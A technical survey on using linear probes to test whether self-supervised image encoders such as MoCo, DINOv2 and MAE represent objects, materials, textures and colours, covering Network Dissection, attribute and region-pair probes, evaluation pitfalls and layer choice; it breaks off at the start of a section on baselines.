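# Probing self-supervised image models for objects, materials, textures and colours

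## The encoders, the concepts and the linear probe

A self-supervised image encoder is a neural network that learns from unlabelled images to turn a picture into a vector of numbers, called its features. Engineers reuse these features for tasks such as classifying photographs, outlining objects or estimating depth. The network never receives the words "dog", "wood" or "red" during training, so researchers have to find out afterwards which of these concepts the features carry. Their standard tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that they train on the features with labels while the encoder stays frozen.

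Given the features of a photograph of a red wooden chair, one probe is trained to predict "chair", another "wood" and another "red". If the chair probe does much better than the red probe over many photographs, the encoder may have learned objects and dropped colours, or the features may still contain colour in a form that a linear classifier cannot use. The colour labels may also be unreliable, since people disagree about where red ends and brown begins. The wood probe might score well only by detecting chairs, because many chairs are wooden. Choosing between such explanations requires knowing how the encoder learned, what a linear classifier can compute and what the labels mean.

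### How the encoders learn

An encoder trained without labels needs a substitute task, called a pretext task. Early pretext tasks included colouring greyscale photographs and solving jigsaw puzzles. Most encoders that researchers now probe come from four later families.

Contrastive methods train the encoder to match two altered views of the same picture. In MoCo, the method that He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, introduced, each view is a random crop with random changes of colour. The encoder turns one view into a vector q and a second encoder turns the other into a vector k₊. Write a₊ for the dot product of q and k₊, a measure of how closely the two vectors agree, divided by a constant τ. Write a₁, …, a_K for the same quantity with K vectors from other images in place of k₊. Training then lowers the loss

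$$L = \log\left(e^{a_+} + e^{a_1} + \dots + e^{a_K}\right) - a_+$$

The constant τ (0.07 in MoCo) controls how sharply the loss separates near matches from exact ones. The loss is low only when q lies close to its partner and far from the rest. MoCo keeps the vectors of other images in a queue, and the weights of its second encoder slowly follow those of the main encoder. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which has no queue and compares each view with the rest of the current batch. A batch of 8,192 images supplies 16,382 non-matching views for every matching pair.

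Chen and colleagues randomly distort colours during training because two crops of one photograph usually share a colour distribution, so a network could otherwise pair them by their colour histograms and learn little else. This training rewards encoders in this family for ignoring colour, which might make "red" harder to probe than "chair". The effect may be limited, though, because SimCLR applies its loss to the output of a small extra network, the projection head, which is discarded after training. Probes read the layer before it, where information that the loss discourages can survive.

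Self-distillation needs no non-matching images. It trains one copy of a network, the student, to reproduce the output of another copy, the teacher, for a different view of the same picture. *How to Build Robust, Scalable Models for GSV-Based Indicators in Neighborhood Research* (2026) describes DINO, the best-known method of this family, in which gradients update the student, the teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, and training matches small local crops to large global ones. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are larger successors. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a network of 6.7 billion parameters, with a main dataset of 1,689 million web images. Their loss combines an image-level term, a term that trains the student to predict features of hidden patches, and a small term that spreads apart the features in a batch.

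Even when an encoder is trained without labels, people choose its training images. One in ten of DINOv3's training batches contains only images from ImageNet, the main benchmark for recognising objects, and another part of the data consists of web images that resemble selected benchmark datasets. In a shorter trial run by Siméoni and colleagues, a linear classifier reached 87.2% accuracy on ImageNet when the encoder was trained on this mixture, compared with 84.8% when it was trained on raw web images. If such an encoder does well on object categories, this may be partly because of how people chose the images.

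Clustering methods group images by their features and use the groups as training targets. *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* (Laina, Asano and Vedaldi, 2022) gives the example of SwAV, which clusters the images within each small batch and requires only that different views of the same image receive consistent assignments. Colour distortion can also be used to make these views.

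Masked reconstruction methods such as the masked autoencoder (MAE) hide patches of an image and learn to fill in the missing pixels. If a patch hides the leg of a red chair, the network has to predict red pixels, so the task gives it no reason to discard colour. A related method, I-JEPA, predicts the features of hidden regions instead of their pixels. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) tests a variant of I-JEPA on counting objects and judging depth, on the premise that methods that enforce agreement between views typically lose such low-level geometric cues. This premise concerns geometry, and applying it to materials or textures would require a separate test.

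The architecture also determines which numbers a probe can read. A ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, averages its last feature maps over the whole image into one vector of 2,048 numbers. A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares and produces one vector for each, called a patch token, plus one summary vector, the CLS token. Probes on the CLS token and the patch tokens can give different results. As Siméoni and colleagues trained their large model, a linear classifier on the CLS token kept improving on ImageNet, but a linear layer that used the patch tokens to outline objects got worse after about 200,000 training steps and eventually fell below its early level. They repaired the patch tokens by adding a loss that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the network. So the patch tokens on a chair's seat may encode "wood" even if a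 probe on the CLS token scores low for it.

### The linear probe

Write f(x) for the D features of an image x, and suppose there are C possible labels. The probe is

$$p(y \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W f(x) + b)$$

where W is a table of C × D weights and b a list of C constants. Each row of W gives one label a score, a weighted sum of all the features. The softmax turns the scores s₁, …, s_C into probabilities by dividing exp(s_c) by the sum of all the exponentials. Training adjusts W and b, and nothing else, to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p(correct label | x) over the labelled training images. The researcher then measures accuracy on images that the probe has not seen.

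The probe on ResNet-50 features has 22,539 adjustable numbers for eleven colours and 2,049,000 for the thousand classes of ImageNet. When several concepts can apply to the same image, such as one of a chair with wooden legs and a leather seat, researchers usually train a separate yes-or-no probe for each concept. In *Explaining Self-Supervised Image Representations with Visual Probing* (2021), Basaj, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues trained a hundred such classifiers per encoder, one for each recurring kind of image fragment. They took the idea from language research, where similar probes test whether a sentence's vector records the sentence's length or the presence of a given word.

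Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the method its name. They compared probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in a network without changing it. They also noted that fitting a linear classifier with cross-entropy is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The settings still matter in practice. When He and colleagues trained a probe on MoCo's features, a search over settings led them to a learning rate of 30, and they inferred that these features can differ substantially in scale from features learned with labels. A probe with badly chosen settings may stop well short of its optimum, which makes the encoder's features look worse than they are.

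Why keep the classifier so simple? A more flexible one would usually score higher. The trouble is that the pixels already contain everything the features do. In information theory this is the data processing inequality: the features f(x) can share no more information with a label y than the image x does,

$$I(f(x); y) \le I(x; y)$$

A sufficiently powerful classifier could recover "chair" from the raw image, so its success would show nothing about the encoder. Laina and colleagues note that, without any constraint, the best probe would take the raw image as its input.

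Alain and Bengio trained linear probes on different layers of a ResNet-50 that had been trained on ImageNet with labels. A probe on the input pixels got 99% of the validation images wrong, compared with 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. The later layers cannot contain more information about the label than the pixels do, but they arrange the images so that flat boundaries separate the classes better. In this literature, "decodable" therefore describes the format of information as much as its content. Alain and Bengio also found that random, untrained layers made handwritten digits easier to classify, which is one reason later studies compare their encoders with untrained ones.

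Researchers now routinely train probes on frozen features. *DINOv2* (2023) evaluates its encoders mainly with simple classifiers on frozen features, and reports only modest gains on ImageNet from retraining the whole network. For *CanViT* (2026), the researchers ran each of the five smaller DINOv3 transformers over the images and saved the CLS tokens to disk before training the probes, so the encoders could not adapt to the labels.

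Even a linear probe can memorise its training images. With 2,048 features, it can fit any yes-or-no labelling of 2,049 images perfectly, unless the images happen to lie in some special arrangement. Accuracy on the training images is therefore uninformative, and accuracy on the test images depends on how they were held out. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) uses colour probes that predict the typical colour of an object. The experimenters divided 708 object classes into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, because otherwise a probe could learn to recognise bananas and answer "yellow". They could not do the same for object recognition, because a probe cannot name a class that was missing from its training labels, so they held out individual images of each class instead. Comparing the two accuracies directly would be unfair to the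 colour probe, because only that probe has to generalise to unfamiliar objects.

### A small example

An example with four images and two features shows how a linear probe can miss information that is plainly present in the features. Suppose an encoder places the images as follows.

| Image | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| red square | 0 | 0 |
| blue square | 0 | 1 |
| blue circle | 1 | 0 |
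| red circle | 1 | 1 |

Both squares have 0 for feature 1 and both circles have 1, so the vertical line at 0.5 separates them and a shape probe reaches 100% accuracy.

No line separates the reds from the blues. Suppose some weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b gave both reds a positive score and both blues a negative one. The reds score b and w₁ + w₂ + b, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b. The blues score w₂ + b and w₁ + b, which add up to the same number. That number would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible. A line can still get three of the four images right by cutting off one corner, but cross-entropy training does not produce that line. The loss is lowest at w₁ = w₂ = b = 0, where the probe gives every image a 50% chance of being red. Laina and colleagues draw a similar picture, with clusters of images in place of single points, and put the colour probe at 50%, which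 is chance.

The features still determine each image's colour, because each image sits at its own corner. A linear probe can even detect "red square" as a single concept, since one line can separate that corner from the other three. Adding a third feature, the product of the first two, makes colour linear as well, because 1 − feature 1 − feature 2 + 2 × (feature 1 × feature 2) equals 1 for the reds and 0 for the blues. A classifier with one hidden layer can form such a combination without being given the third feature.

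A failed linear probe thus supports the claim that colour is not linearly decodable, but not the broader claim that the encoder discarded it. Laina and colleagues address this problem by predicting in the opposite direction, from concept labels to clusters of features. Other researchers keep the linear probe and define what they measure as information that can be decoded linearly.

### Objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours

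Studies in this field sort nameable concepts into groups. An object is a thing one can point to and count, such as a chair or a dog. A scene is the kind of place the whole picture shows, such as a kitchen or a coast. A material is what a surface is made of, a texture is the surface's visible pattern, whatever the material, and a colour is one named by a few basic colour words. The table gives a usual source of labels for each group and the group's share of Broden, a dataset that combines all the groups.

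| Concept group | Examples | Usual label source | Labels in Broden | Average images per label in Broden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | chair, dog | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 584 | 491 |
| Scene | kitchen, coast | Places365, 365 classes | 468 | 38 |
| Material | wood, brick | Materials in Context, 23 classes including "background" | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | striped, bubbly | Describable Textures, 47 classes | 47 | 140 |
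| Colour | red, blue | 11 basic colour names | 11 | 59,250 |

Raw accuracies are hard to compare because the datasets have different numbers of classes. A random guess is right about 9% of the time among eleven equally common colours, but only 0.1% of the time among a thousand equally common objects. The images differ too. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, each with a single label and most showing one prominent object. Describable Textures consists of close-ups in which the pattern fills the frame, so a probe that recognises stripes there may still fail on a striped cushion in the corner of a living room. Visual Attributes in the Wild is closer to the chair problem because it labels individual objects in ordinary photographs with attributes, including colours and materials.

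ImageNet's labels don't record whether a chair is wooden or red. Laina and colleagues therefore trained other networks on Materials in Context and Describable Textures and used them to label the ImageNet pictures. They argue that these networks' errors are small compared with the noise in the relation between concepts and features. That may well be true for the overall ranking of encoders, but the argument is weaker for comparisons between concept groups, because a poor texture labeller would make every encoder look bad at texture.

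The groups are also less distinct than the table suggests. COCO, a large collection of photographs with outlined regions, separates countable "things" from "stuff", such as grass, sky, snow and wall. Laina and colleagues count its 91 stuff classes as materials, although sky and grass are as much features of the scene as materials. They also classify colour as texture. Fur is a material by the definition above, but its hairs also form an easily recognised pattern, so a "fur" probe could be detecting either the material or the pattern. Depending on how a study classifies such cases, its "material" score can move closer to its scene score or its texture score.

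### Network Dissection and Broden

Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced Broden in *Network Dissection* (2017), an early attempt to compare all these groups within one network. They merged five existing datasets and used a program to assign one of eleven colour names to every pixel. *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling* (2019) reports that Broden has over 60,000 images. The labels overlap by design, so a pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Besides the five groups in the table, Broden has 234 labels for object parts. Bau and colleagues count 1,197 concepts in total, but the six groups add up to 1,376, possibly because some words appear in more than one group.

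The method examines one unit at a time, where a unit is one channel of a convolutional layer, and trains no classifier. It finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all image locations, and the regions above that level form a mask. For each concept, it adds up the area shared by the mask and the concept's labelled regions across the dataset, then divides this by the total area that either covers. If the ratio exceeds 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for the concept. A unit that qualifies for several concepts is assigned the one with the highest ratio.

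Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, extended the work and checked it against human descriptions. They used an AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained with labels to classify scenes. Of the 57 interpretable units in its first layer, 36 responded to colours and 2 to objects. The 194 interpretable units in the fifth layer included 12 for colours, 23 for textures, 8 for materials and 114 for objects. People agreed most about the fifth layer and found textures in the lower layers harder to name. Some units had two reasonable names. For example, human raters called one a "windows" detector, while the method matched it to the texture "chequered". Low-level labels seem less certain for people as well as machines, which limits what any probe trained on them can achieve.

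Bau and colleagues also examined self-supervised AlexNets, which had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. A network trained to colour grey pictures had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because it never received colour as input. Bau and colleagues suggested that units come to represent whatever the training task requires. This idea still guides much of the field, but the results come from the pretext tasks of 2017 and may not hold for MoCo, DINOv3 or MAE.

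A more basic difference is that Network Dissection tests whether a single unit detects a concept, whereas a linear probe can combine all 2,048 features. An encoder with no "red" unit can therefore still support a perfect "red" probe. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the features of AlexNet's fifth layer, which mixes the units but loses no information, and the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Such a rotation would not change the accuracy a linear probe can reach. If Q is the rotation, the weights WQᵀ on the rotated features Qf(x) give the same scores as W on f(x), because QᵀQ is the identity.

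## Linear probes on ordinary photographs

*Seeing What Tastes Good* (Oneata, Elliott and Frank, 2025) is the widest recent test of attributes. It trains a separate linear probe for each of 278 attributes, such as "is green", "made of wood" and "lays eggs", on ten image encoders, with an untrained encoder as a control. Some of the encoders learned from images alone, some from object labels, and others from captions. CLIP and the later SigLIP learn to give an image and its caption similar vectors, and the captions include words for materials and colours as well as objects. Comparing these groups gives an idea of how much an encoder can learn about attributes without words.

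### Attributes of familiar objects

The photographs come from THINGS, a collection of images of 1,854 kinds of object. The attributes come from a psychological study in which people wrote down the properties of familiar things. Such lists leave out much that is true but too obvious to mention, such as that cats have teeth. Oneata and colleagues therefore had the language model GPT-4o judge every pairing of an object with an attribute, more than 515,000 in all. They checked ten attributes and found that GPT-4o confirmed 94–100% of the pairs people had listed. This check would detect attributes that GPT-4o wrongly left out but not ones it wrongly added, so the labels may include too many attributes.

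For each kind of object, the researchers averaged the last layer's features over all positions in the image and then over all the photographs, so "chair" became a single vector. The "made of wood" probe therefore predicts whether chairs are commonly wooden, and any photograph of a steel chair is averaged into the same vector. Colour attributes similarly refer to an object's canonical colour. The researchers divided the kinds of object into five groups, trained each probe on four and tested it on the fifth. Testing on new kinds of object matters because a linear probe on the 1,024 features of DINOv2's large version could memorise its training set of only about 1,480 objects.

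Most attributes apply to few objects, so a probe that always answered "no" would have high accuracy. Oneata and colleagues use the F₁ score instead. Write P for precision, the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are correct, and R for recall, the share of true cases that it finds. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If a share p of objects has the attribute and a probe predicts "yes" at random for the same share, P, R and F₁ are all about p. "Tastes good" applies to 335 of the 1,854 objects, so random guessing would give an F₁ of about 18%. Oneata and colleagues subtract this chance level, which averages 11.4 points over all attributes, and call the remainder selectivity. The table also includes the ImageNet accuracies they list for the same encoders.

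| Encoder | Training signal | Training images | Attribute selectivity | Reported ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, untrained | none | none | 15.4 | – |
| MAE | hidden patches | 1.3 million | 35.6 | 85.9% |
| DINOv2 | self-distillation, hidden patches | 142 million | 44.5 | 86.3% |
| Swin-V2 | hidden patches, possibly labels | 14 million | 47.0 | 87.7% |
| Max ViT, smaller dataset | object labels | 1.3 million | 29.0 | 85.2% |
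| Max ViT, larger dataset | object labels | 14 million | 43.3 | 88.3% |
| CLIP | captions | 400 million | 48.4 | 83.9% |
| SigLIP | captions | 4 billion | 50.1 | 83.2% |

The untrained network scores 15.4, so even random weights preserve some usable cues. MAE scores 20 points higher than the untrained network, and DINOv2 scores 29 points higher. The difference between MAE and DINOv2 may have little to do with their training tasks, because DINOv2 was trained on about a hundred times as many images.

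Oneata and colleagues describe Swin-V2 as self-supervised and call it the best encoder trained on images alone. However, the name of the checkpoint they list usually denotes a version trained to classify ImageNet pictures with labels. If they used that version, the best self-supervised score is DINOv2's 44.5. That would also undermine their suggestion that training with labels harms the learning of attributes, which rests on Swin-V2 doing better than Max ViT. MAE's results still support the suggestion, since MAE scored higher than the smaller Max ViT and both learned from 1.3 million images. Labels might have this effect because properties shared by many classes are of little use in the last layer for telling a thousand classes apart.

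SigLIP has the highest score, but it beats DINOv2 by less than six points and was trained on almost thirty times as many images. So captions may help, but much of what these probes can predict doesn't depend on them. Attributes that are hard for one encoder tend to be hard for the others. Across all models, the easiest attribute is "is a mammal" and the hardest is "different sizes", which describes variation within a category that no single photograph can show.

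Oneata and colleagues sort the attributes into ten types. Taxonomic attributes, visible motion and taste are the easiest to predict. The image encoders generally do better than older word vectors on colours, as one might expect, but also on attributes concerning function and general knowledge. Although a photograph does not show taste, a probe can predict "tastes sweet" by detecting food, just as it can predict "eats grass" by detecting certain animals.

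To examine this shortcut, the researchers measured what share of the objects with each attribute fall into a single broad category, such as food or animals. Across the 278 attributes, this share has a correlation of 0.55 with DINOv2's selectivity and 0.59 with CLIP's. It therefore accounts statistically for about 30% of the variation in DINOv2's scores (0.55² ≈ 0.30). The correlation for the untrained network is 0.34, so part of the pattern arises without any learning.

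Results for single attributes fit this account. The researchers report that Swin-V2's selectivity is 78.5 for "has 4 legs" and 72.9 for "tastes sweet", but only 46.1 for "made of wood", an attribute shared by furniture, tools and toys. CLIP's image encoder scores 76.6, 72.9 and 47.8 on the same three. They also ran the probes on Gemma, a language model that received only sentences about each object. It scored 49.7 for "made of wood", slightly more than either image encoder. Because Gemma received no images, a good score for "made of wood" on this dataset may reflect only what a model has learned about which kinds of thing tend to be wooden, not how wood looks.

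Some of the errors have similar causes. Linear probes on both Swin-V2 and CLIP predict that a tablecloth has four legs, probably because the photographs also show tables.

### Does object accuracy predict attribute accuracy?

Engineers usually choose an encoder by its ImageNet score, but the table above gives mixed evidence on whether this score also indicates how well the encoder represents materials and textures. Among the seven trained encoders, the rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and attribute selectivity is about −0.4, where +1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. The correlation is negative because CLIP and SigLIP have the lowest ImageNet accuracies and the highest attribute scores. Without them it is +0.7, but that is based on five encoders. The ImageNet figures are also not all comparable, because MAE's probably comes from retraining the whole network instead of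 training a linear probe.

In 2021, Basaj and colleagues compared four self-supervised methods, each used to train a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They cut each image into fragments of similar colour, called superpixels, and used GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet with labels, to turn each fragment into features. They then clustered these features to form groups of similar fragments, which they call visual words because they recur across images as words recur across sentences. They restricted the data to 55 classes of animals, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and fruits, and kept the 100 visual words that mattered most to GoogLeNet's predictions.

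Their probes then used the whole image's features to predict which visual words it contained. Other probes predicted how many different words an image contained, how large a fragment was, and whether a fragment had been replaced with one from another picture. Each score is an AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

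| Encoder | ImageNet accuracy | Which words | Number of words | Fragment size | Replaced fragment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v1 | 60.6% | 0.790 | 0.868 | 0.937 | 0.559 |
| SimCLR v2 | 71.7% | 0.800 | 0.877 | 0.964 | 0.625 |
| BYOL | 72.3% | 0.795 | 0.876 | 0.961 | 0.615 |
| SwAV | 75.3% | 0.761 | 0.838 | 0.956 | 0.530 |

SwAV is the best of the four encoders at recognising objects and the worst at predicting visual words. MoCo v1 is almost 15 points behind SwAV on ImageNet but predicts visual words better. Basaj and colleagues conclude that knowledge of visual words contributes only partly to object accuracy. Four encoders are too few to establish a trend, and three of the word scores are within 0.01 of each other. The result is still evidence against assuming that a better object encoder is better at everything else. All four methods predate DINOv2, so the exact scores are mainly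 of historical interest.

The averages hide large differences between words. Basaj and colleagues asked people to describe the five visual words that the probes predicted best and the five they predicted worst. People saw distinct, uneven textures in the best five and more uniform textures in the worst five. MoCo v1 was better than the other encoders on uneven textures, while SimCLR v2, BYOL and SwAV were above average on uniform ones.

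The researchers suggest that self-supervised encoders represent patterns especially well, although they note that earlier work suggested the opposite. The result could also come from their labels. A patch of smooth grey could belong to a car door, a wall or an elephant, so GoogLeNet's features may assign such patches to visual words less consistently than they assign stripes or scales. Any probe would then do worse on the smooth patches. Unlike the Describable Textures labels, the visual words don't always describe textures, because a fragment may show a wheel or an eye rather than a surface.

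### Comparing the materials of two regions

A probe on the whole image cannot easily distinguish a wooden chair on a carpet from a padded chair on a wooden floor. *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding* (Zhan, Zheng and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) avoids this problem by comparing two regions of the same photograph. For materials, it uses a dataset in which people labelled every pixel with one of 46 categories, such as wood, glass or fabric. The probe predicts whether the two regions have the same material, without having to name it.

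The researchers average an encoder's features over each region, which gives two vectors v_A and v_B. They then take the absolute difference in every feature and train a linear classifier on the result:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot |v_A - v_B| + b$$

For materials, the training set had 18,520 pairs from 400 photographs and the test set had 41,824 pairs from another 1,000, with equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs. The best layer of each encoder was chosen on a separate set of images. The same procedure works for other relations, such as whether one object supports another, so the material scores can be compared with scores for those relations. In the table, OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP, and the scores are AUC values, where 50 is chance.

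| Relation between the regions | DINO | DINOv2 | OpenCLIP | Best DINOv2 layer, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same material | 78.8 | 83.5 | 78.7 | 23 |
| Same plane | 91.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 24 |
| Perpendicular planes | 71.3 | 82.1 | 71.8 | 22 |
| One supports the other | 90.8 | 92.8 | 90.6 | 40 |
| Object and its shadow | 92.2 | 95.8 | 94.9 | 29 |
| Parts of one partly hidden object | 79.9 | 84.4 | 81.2 | 29 |
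| Which is farther away | 97.1 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 30 |

Zhan and colleagues conclude that DINOv2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion do well on most properties but less well on materials and hidden objects. For materials, DINOv2 scored 83.5 and Stable Diffusion 83.6. A score of 83.5 means that the probe ranks a non-matching pair above a matching one about one time in six. DINOv2's material score is clearly lower than its scores for shadows, support and depth, though its lowest score is for perpendicular planes.

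The original DINO matches OpenCLIP on materials, although it is a much smaller network and was trained only on ImageNet, without captions. This is some evidence that a model can learn to recognise when two surfaces are alike without captions. DINO and OpenCLIP may not be equally good at distinguishing 46 named materials, because comparing two surfaces is a different task from classifying one.

The probe may not rely on materials, because two regions of the same material often belong to the same kind of object. In one example from the dataset, glass covers two framed paintings and the curtain beside them is fabric. A classifier could match the two glass regions by detecting that both are paintings.

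Taking the absolute difference causes a separate problem, which could make the scores too low. Suppose an encoder has two features, (m + o)/√2 and (m − o)/√2, where m describes the material and o the type of object. An ordinary linear probe recovers m by adding the features and dividing by √2. If two regions differ by 1 in material but have the same object type, their feature differences are 0.71 and 0.71. If they differ by 1 in object type but have the same material, the differences are 0.71 and −0.71. Taking absolute values makes the two pairs identical, so the classifier has to give them the same answer, although only the second pair shares a material. Rotating the features would fix this. Unlike an ordinary linear probe, the region-pair probe therefore depends on how the encoder divides information among its features. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge more generally that a low score could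 mean either that the network represents the property poorly or that a linear classifier is too simple to extract it.

### Materials of unfamiliar products

If the same product appears in the training and test images, a material probe can score well by recognising the product. Ye, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Generate Touch*, measured this effect on touch-sensor images rather than ordinary photographs. The sensor, GelSight, presses a soft pad against a surface and records the pad's deformation as a colour image. The researchers applied DINOv2 to 2,093 presses on 71 household objects and trained a linear classifier to choose among seven materials (chance is 14.3%).

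The classifier reached 38.9% accuracy on held-out objects. But the collection contains the same products in several sizes and colours, so the training set might have included a spoon nearly identical to a held-out one. Holding out whole product families lowered accuracy to 34.0%. Also keeping objects with the same material and function, such as six wooden utensils, on the same side of the train-test split lowered it to 27.4%. The margin over chance shrank from 24.6 points to 13.1 with the same encoder, images and labels. With product families held out, a CLIP classifier reached 32.1%, close to DINOv2's 34.0%.

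The classifier also received the average and spread of each colour channel, so even this modest accuracy is not due to DINOv2 alone. The result does not show that DINOv2 is bad at recognising materials in photographs, since a touch image lacks the gloss and colour of the surface and DINOv2 was not trained on such images. But the effect of the split probably applies to photographs too. Splitting them at random would let a material probe benefit from repeated products in the same way, and few collections of web photographs record which products they show.

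Ye and colleagues trained a similar classifier to identify ten objects from touch images recorded with another sensor. It reached 77.3% accuracy, with chance at 10%. All ten objects were in the training data and only the recordings were new, whereas the material test used unfamiliar products, so the higher score may not mean that DINOv2 represents objects far better than materials.

Their main aim was to find out which image compressors preserve materials, but their results also show how a fixed probe can exaggerate a loss of information. When they compressed and reconstructed the touch images with MAGVIT-v2, the pictures still looked close to the originals, but the CLIP classifier's accuracy fell from 32.1% to 22.0%. Retraining the classifier on compressed images with the same labels raised accuracy to 31.7%. Almost all of the useful information was therefore still there, and compression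 had mainly shifted the features away from those the first classifier was trained on.

### A regression test that DINOv2 mostly fails

*Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (Kamitani, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict the material scores above. The paper compares vision networks with recordings of brain activity to test whether both respond in compatible ways to a given change in an image, such as from an inanimate object to an animal. To define such changes, Kamitani needed a third set of features in which each property corresponds to a direction, so he screened three candidate sets on 15 properties, including brightness, colour, texture, materials and whether the image shows an animal.

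The screen used 1,200 photographs from 150 categories. For each property, a linear regression predicted a number y, such as average brightness or 1 for "metallic" and 0 for "not metallic". The score on held-out images was

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where ŷ is the prediction and ȳ the average of y. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is what one gets by predicting the average every time. Features passed the screen for a property if they scored above 0. One candidate was DINOv2's CLS token. Another was DreamSim, which combines the original DINO with two CLIP-type encoders and was tuned to match human judgements of similarity. The third applied CLIP's text encoder to captions that people had written for the photographs, so it involved no image features at all.

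| Property | DINOv2 | DreamSim | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows an animal | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Size of the object in real life | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Place one could walk into | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Metallic surface | −1.52 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| Natural material | −2.21 | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| Brightness | −1.24 | 0.74 | −0.04 |
| Red–green hue | −2.28 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Texture energy | −1.11 | 0.72 | 0.13 |

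DINOv2 passed on only the first three of the 15 properties in the table. It failed on the other twelve, including colour saturation, spatial frequency and whether a person could hold or ride the object. DreamSim passed on all 15. On these results alone, DINOv2 seems to have kept object categories and lost nearly everything else, including materials.

But R² measures something different from a probe's accuracy. Suppose half the images are metallic and labelled 1, the rest are labelled 0, and a regression predicts 2 for each metallic image and −1 for each of the others. Every prediction is off by 1, while always predicting the average would be off by only 0.5, so R² is 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. Yet a threshold at 0.5 classifies every image correctly, and a linear probe would score 100% on the same data, because the regression's direction in the features is right and its predictions only overshoot along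 it.

Having many features makes overshooting more likely. With n training images and D features, ordinary least squares inflates the squared error on new images by a factor of roughly (n − 1)/(n − D − 1) if the features are normally distributed. In five-fold testing, n is 960. The factor is about 5 for DINOv2's CLS token, which has 768 features here, and about 2.1 for DreamSim and the caption vectors, which have 512. If the features could linearly account for half of the variation in a property, the expected R² would be 1 − 5 × 0.5 = −1.5 with 768 features, but only about −0.1 with 512. DINOv2's score for metallic surfaces, −1.52, is about what this calculation gives for features that contain a good deal of information about metal.

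Kamitani used ridge regression, which penalises large weights, so the true inflation is smaller than this. A strong enough penalty would still have pushed the predictions towards the average and kept R² near zero or above. Scores of −1 to −3 therefore indicate that the penalty was too weak for these features, and they cannot show that the information is missing. Kamitani interprets the failures cautiously, as signs that DINOv2 is an unsuitable reference for those properties in this setting.

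The result still indicates how easily the regression can use each property. Under the same conditions, DINOv2's scores for animals and real size are well above zero, so those properties were much easier to recover than hue or material. This agrees with Oneata and colleagues' finding that taxonomic attributes are among the easiest to predict.

### Layers and tokens

Part of the disagreement about DINOv2 and materials may come from where in the network the researchers took their features. Zhan and colleagues averaged features from layer 23 of a 40-layer network over a labelled region. Kamitani used the CLS token of a smaller DINOv2. Oneata and colleagues averaged last-layer features over the whole image.

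In the region-pair tests, materials were easiest to compare a little past the middle of the network, at layer 23 of 40 for DINOv2, 30 of 48 for OpenCLIP and 8 of 12 for the original DINO. Support relations were easiest at DINOv2's last layer. ImageNet classes also become easier to separate towards the end, at least in the ResNet-50 that Alain and Bengio probed, which was trained with labels. If the same is true of self-supervised encoders, a researcher who takes all features from the last layer favours objects over materials. Measuring the size of this bias would require object and material probes at every layer of one encoder.

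Oneata and colleagues also ran their attribute probes on DeBERTa, a network trained on text, and the choice of layer had a large effect. Using its last layer gave a selectivity of 31.4, while averaging its layers up to the sixth gave 45.5. The 14.1-point difference is more than twice the gap between DINOv2 and SigLIP. The researchers searched for good layers in the language models but used only the last layer of the image encoders, whose scores might also rise with a search.

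Averaging over the whole image makes small regions harder to detect. Suppose a transformer divides a photograph into a 16 × 16 grid, producing 256 patch tokens, and that in some direction of the feature space, each patch that shows wood scores 1 and other patches score 0 on average. A wooden chair seat that covers 13 patches raises the image's average by 13/256, or about 0.05. If differences in background give this average a standard deviation of 0.1 across photographs, the seat shifts it by only half a standard deviation. For normally distributed scores, a probe on the average would then rank a photograph with a wooden seat above one without in about 64% of pairs.

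Suppose the same encoder represents chairs in the same way, and that the whole chair covers half the photograph. The average rises by 0.5, or five standard deviations, so a "chair" probe is almost never wrong. The encoder represents both concepts equally well in each patch, so the difference between the near-perfect object probe and the poor material probe comes from averaging alone. With features averaged over the seat, as in the region-pair tests, the "wood" probe would do about as well as the "chair" probe.

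It is harder to predict what the CLS token contains. Attention lets it give some patches more weight than others, so it could in principle pick out the wooden seat. But DINO trains it to contain what different crops of a photograph have in common. A small crop from a picture of a chair may not include the seat, while the floor, the lighting and other parts of the chair can still identify the scene. A texture that fills the frame, as in Describable Textures, appears in every crop, so the CLS token may represent it well even if it largely omits the same pattern on a small cushion.

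## Baselines and controls for comparing concept groups

An object probe can outscore a colour probe on the same encoder for reasons unrelated to the encoder. Suppose the object probe gets 75% of its test images right and the colour probe gets 60%. Ranking the two results requires knowing how hard each test was.

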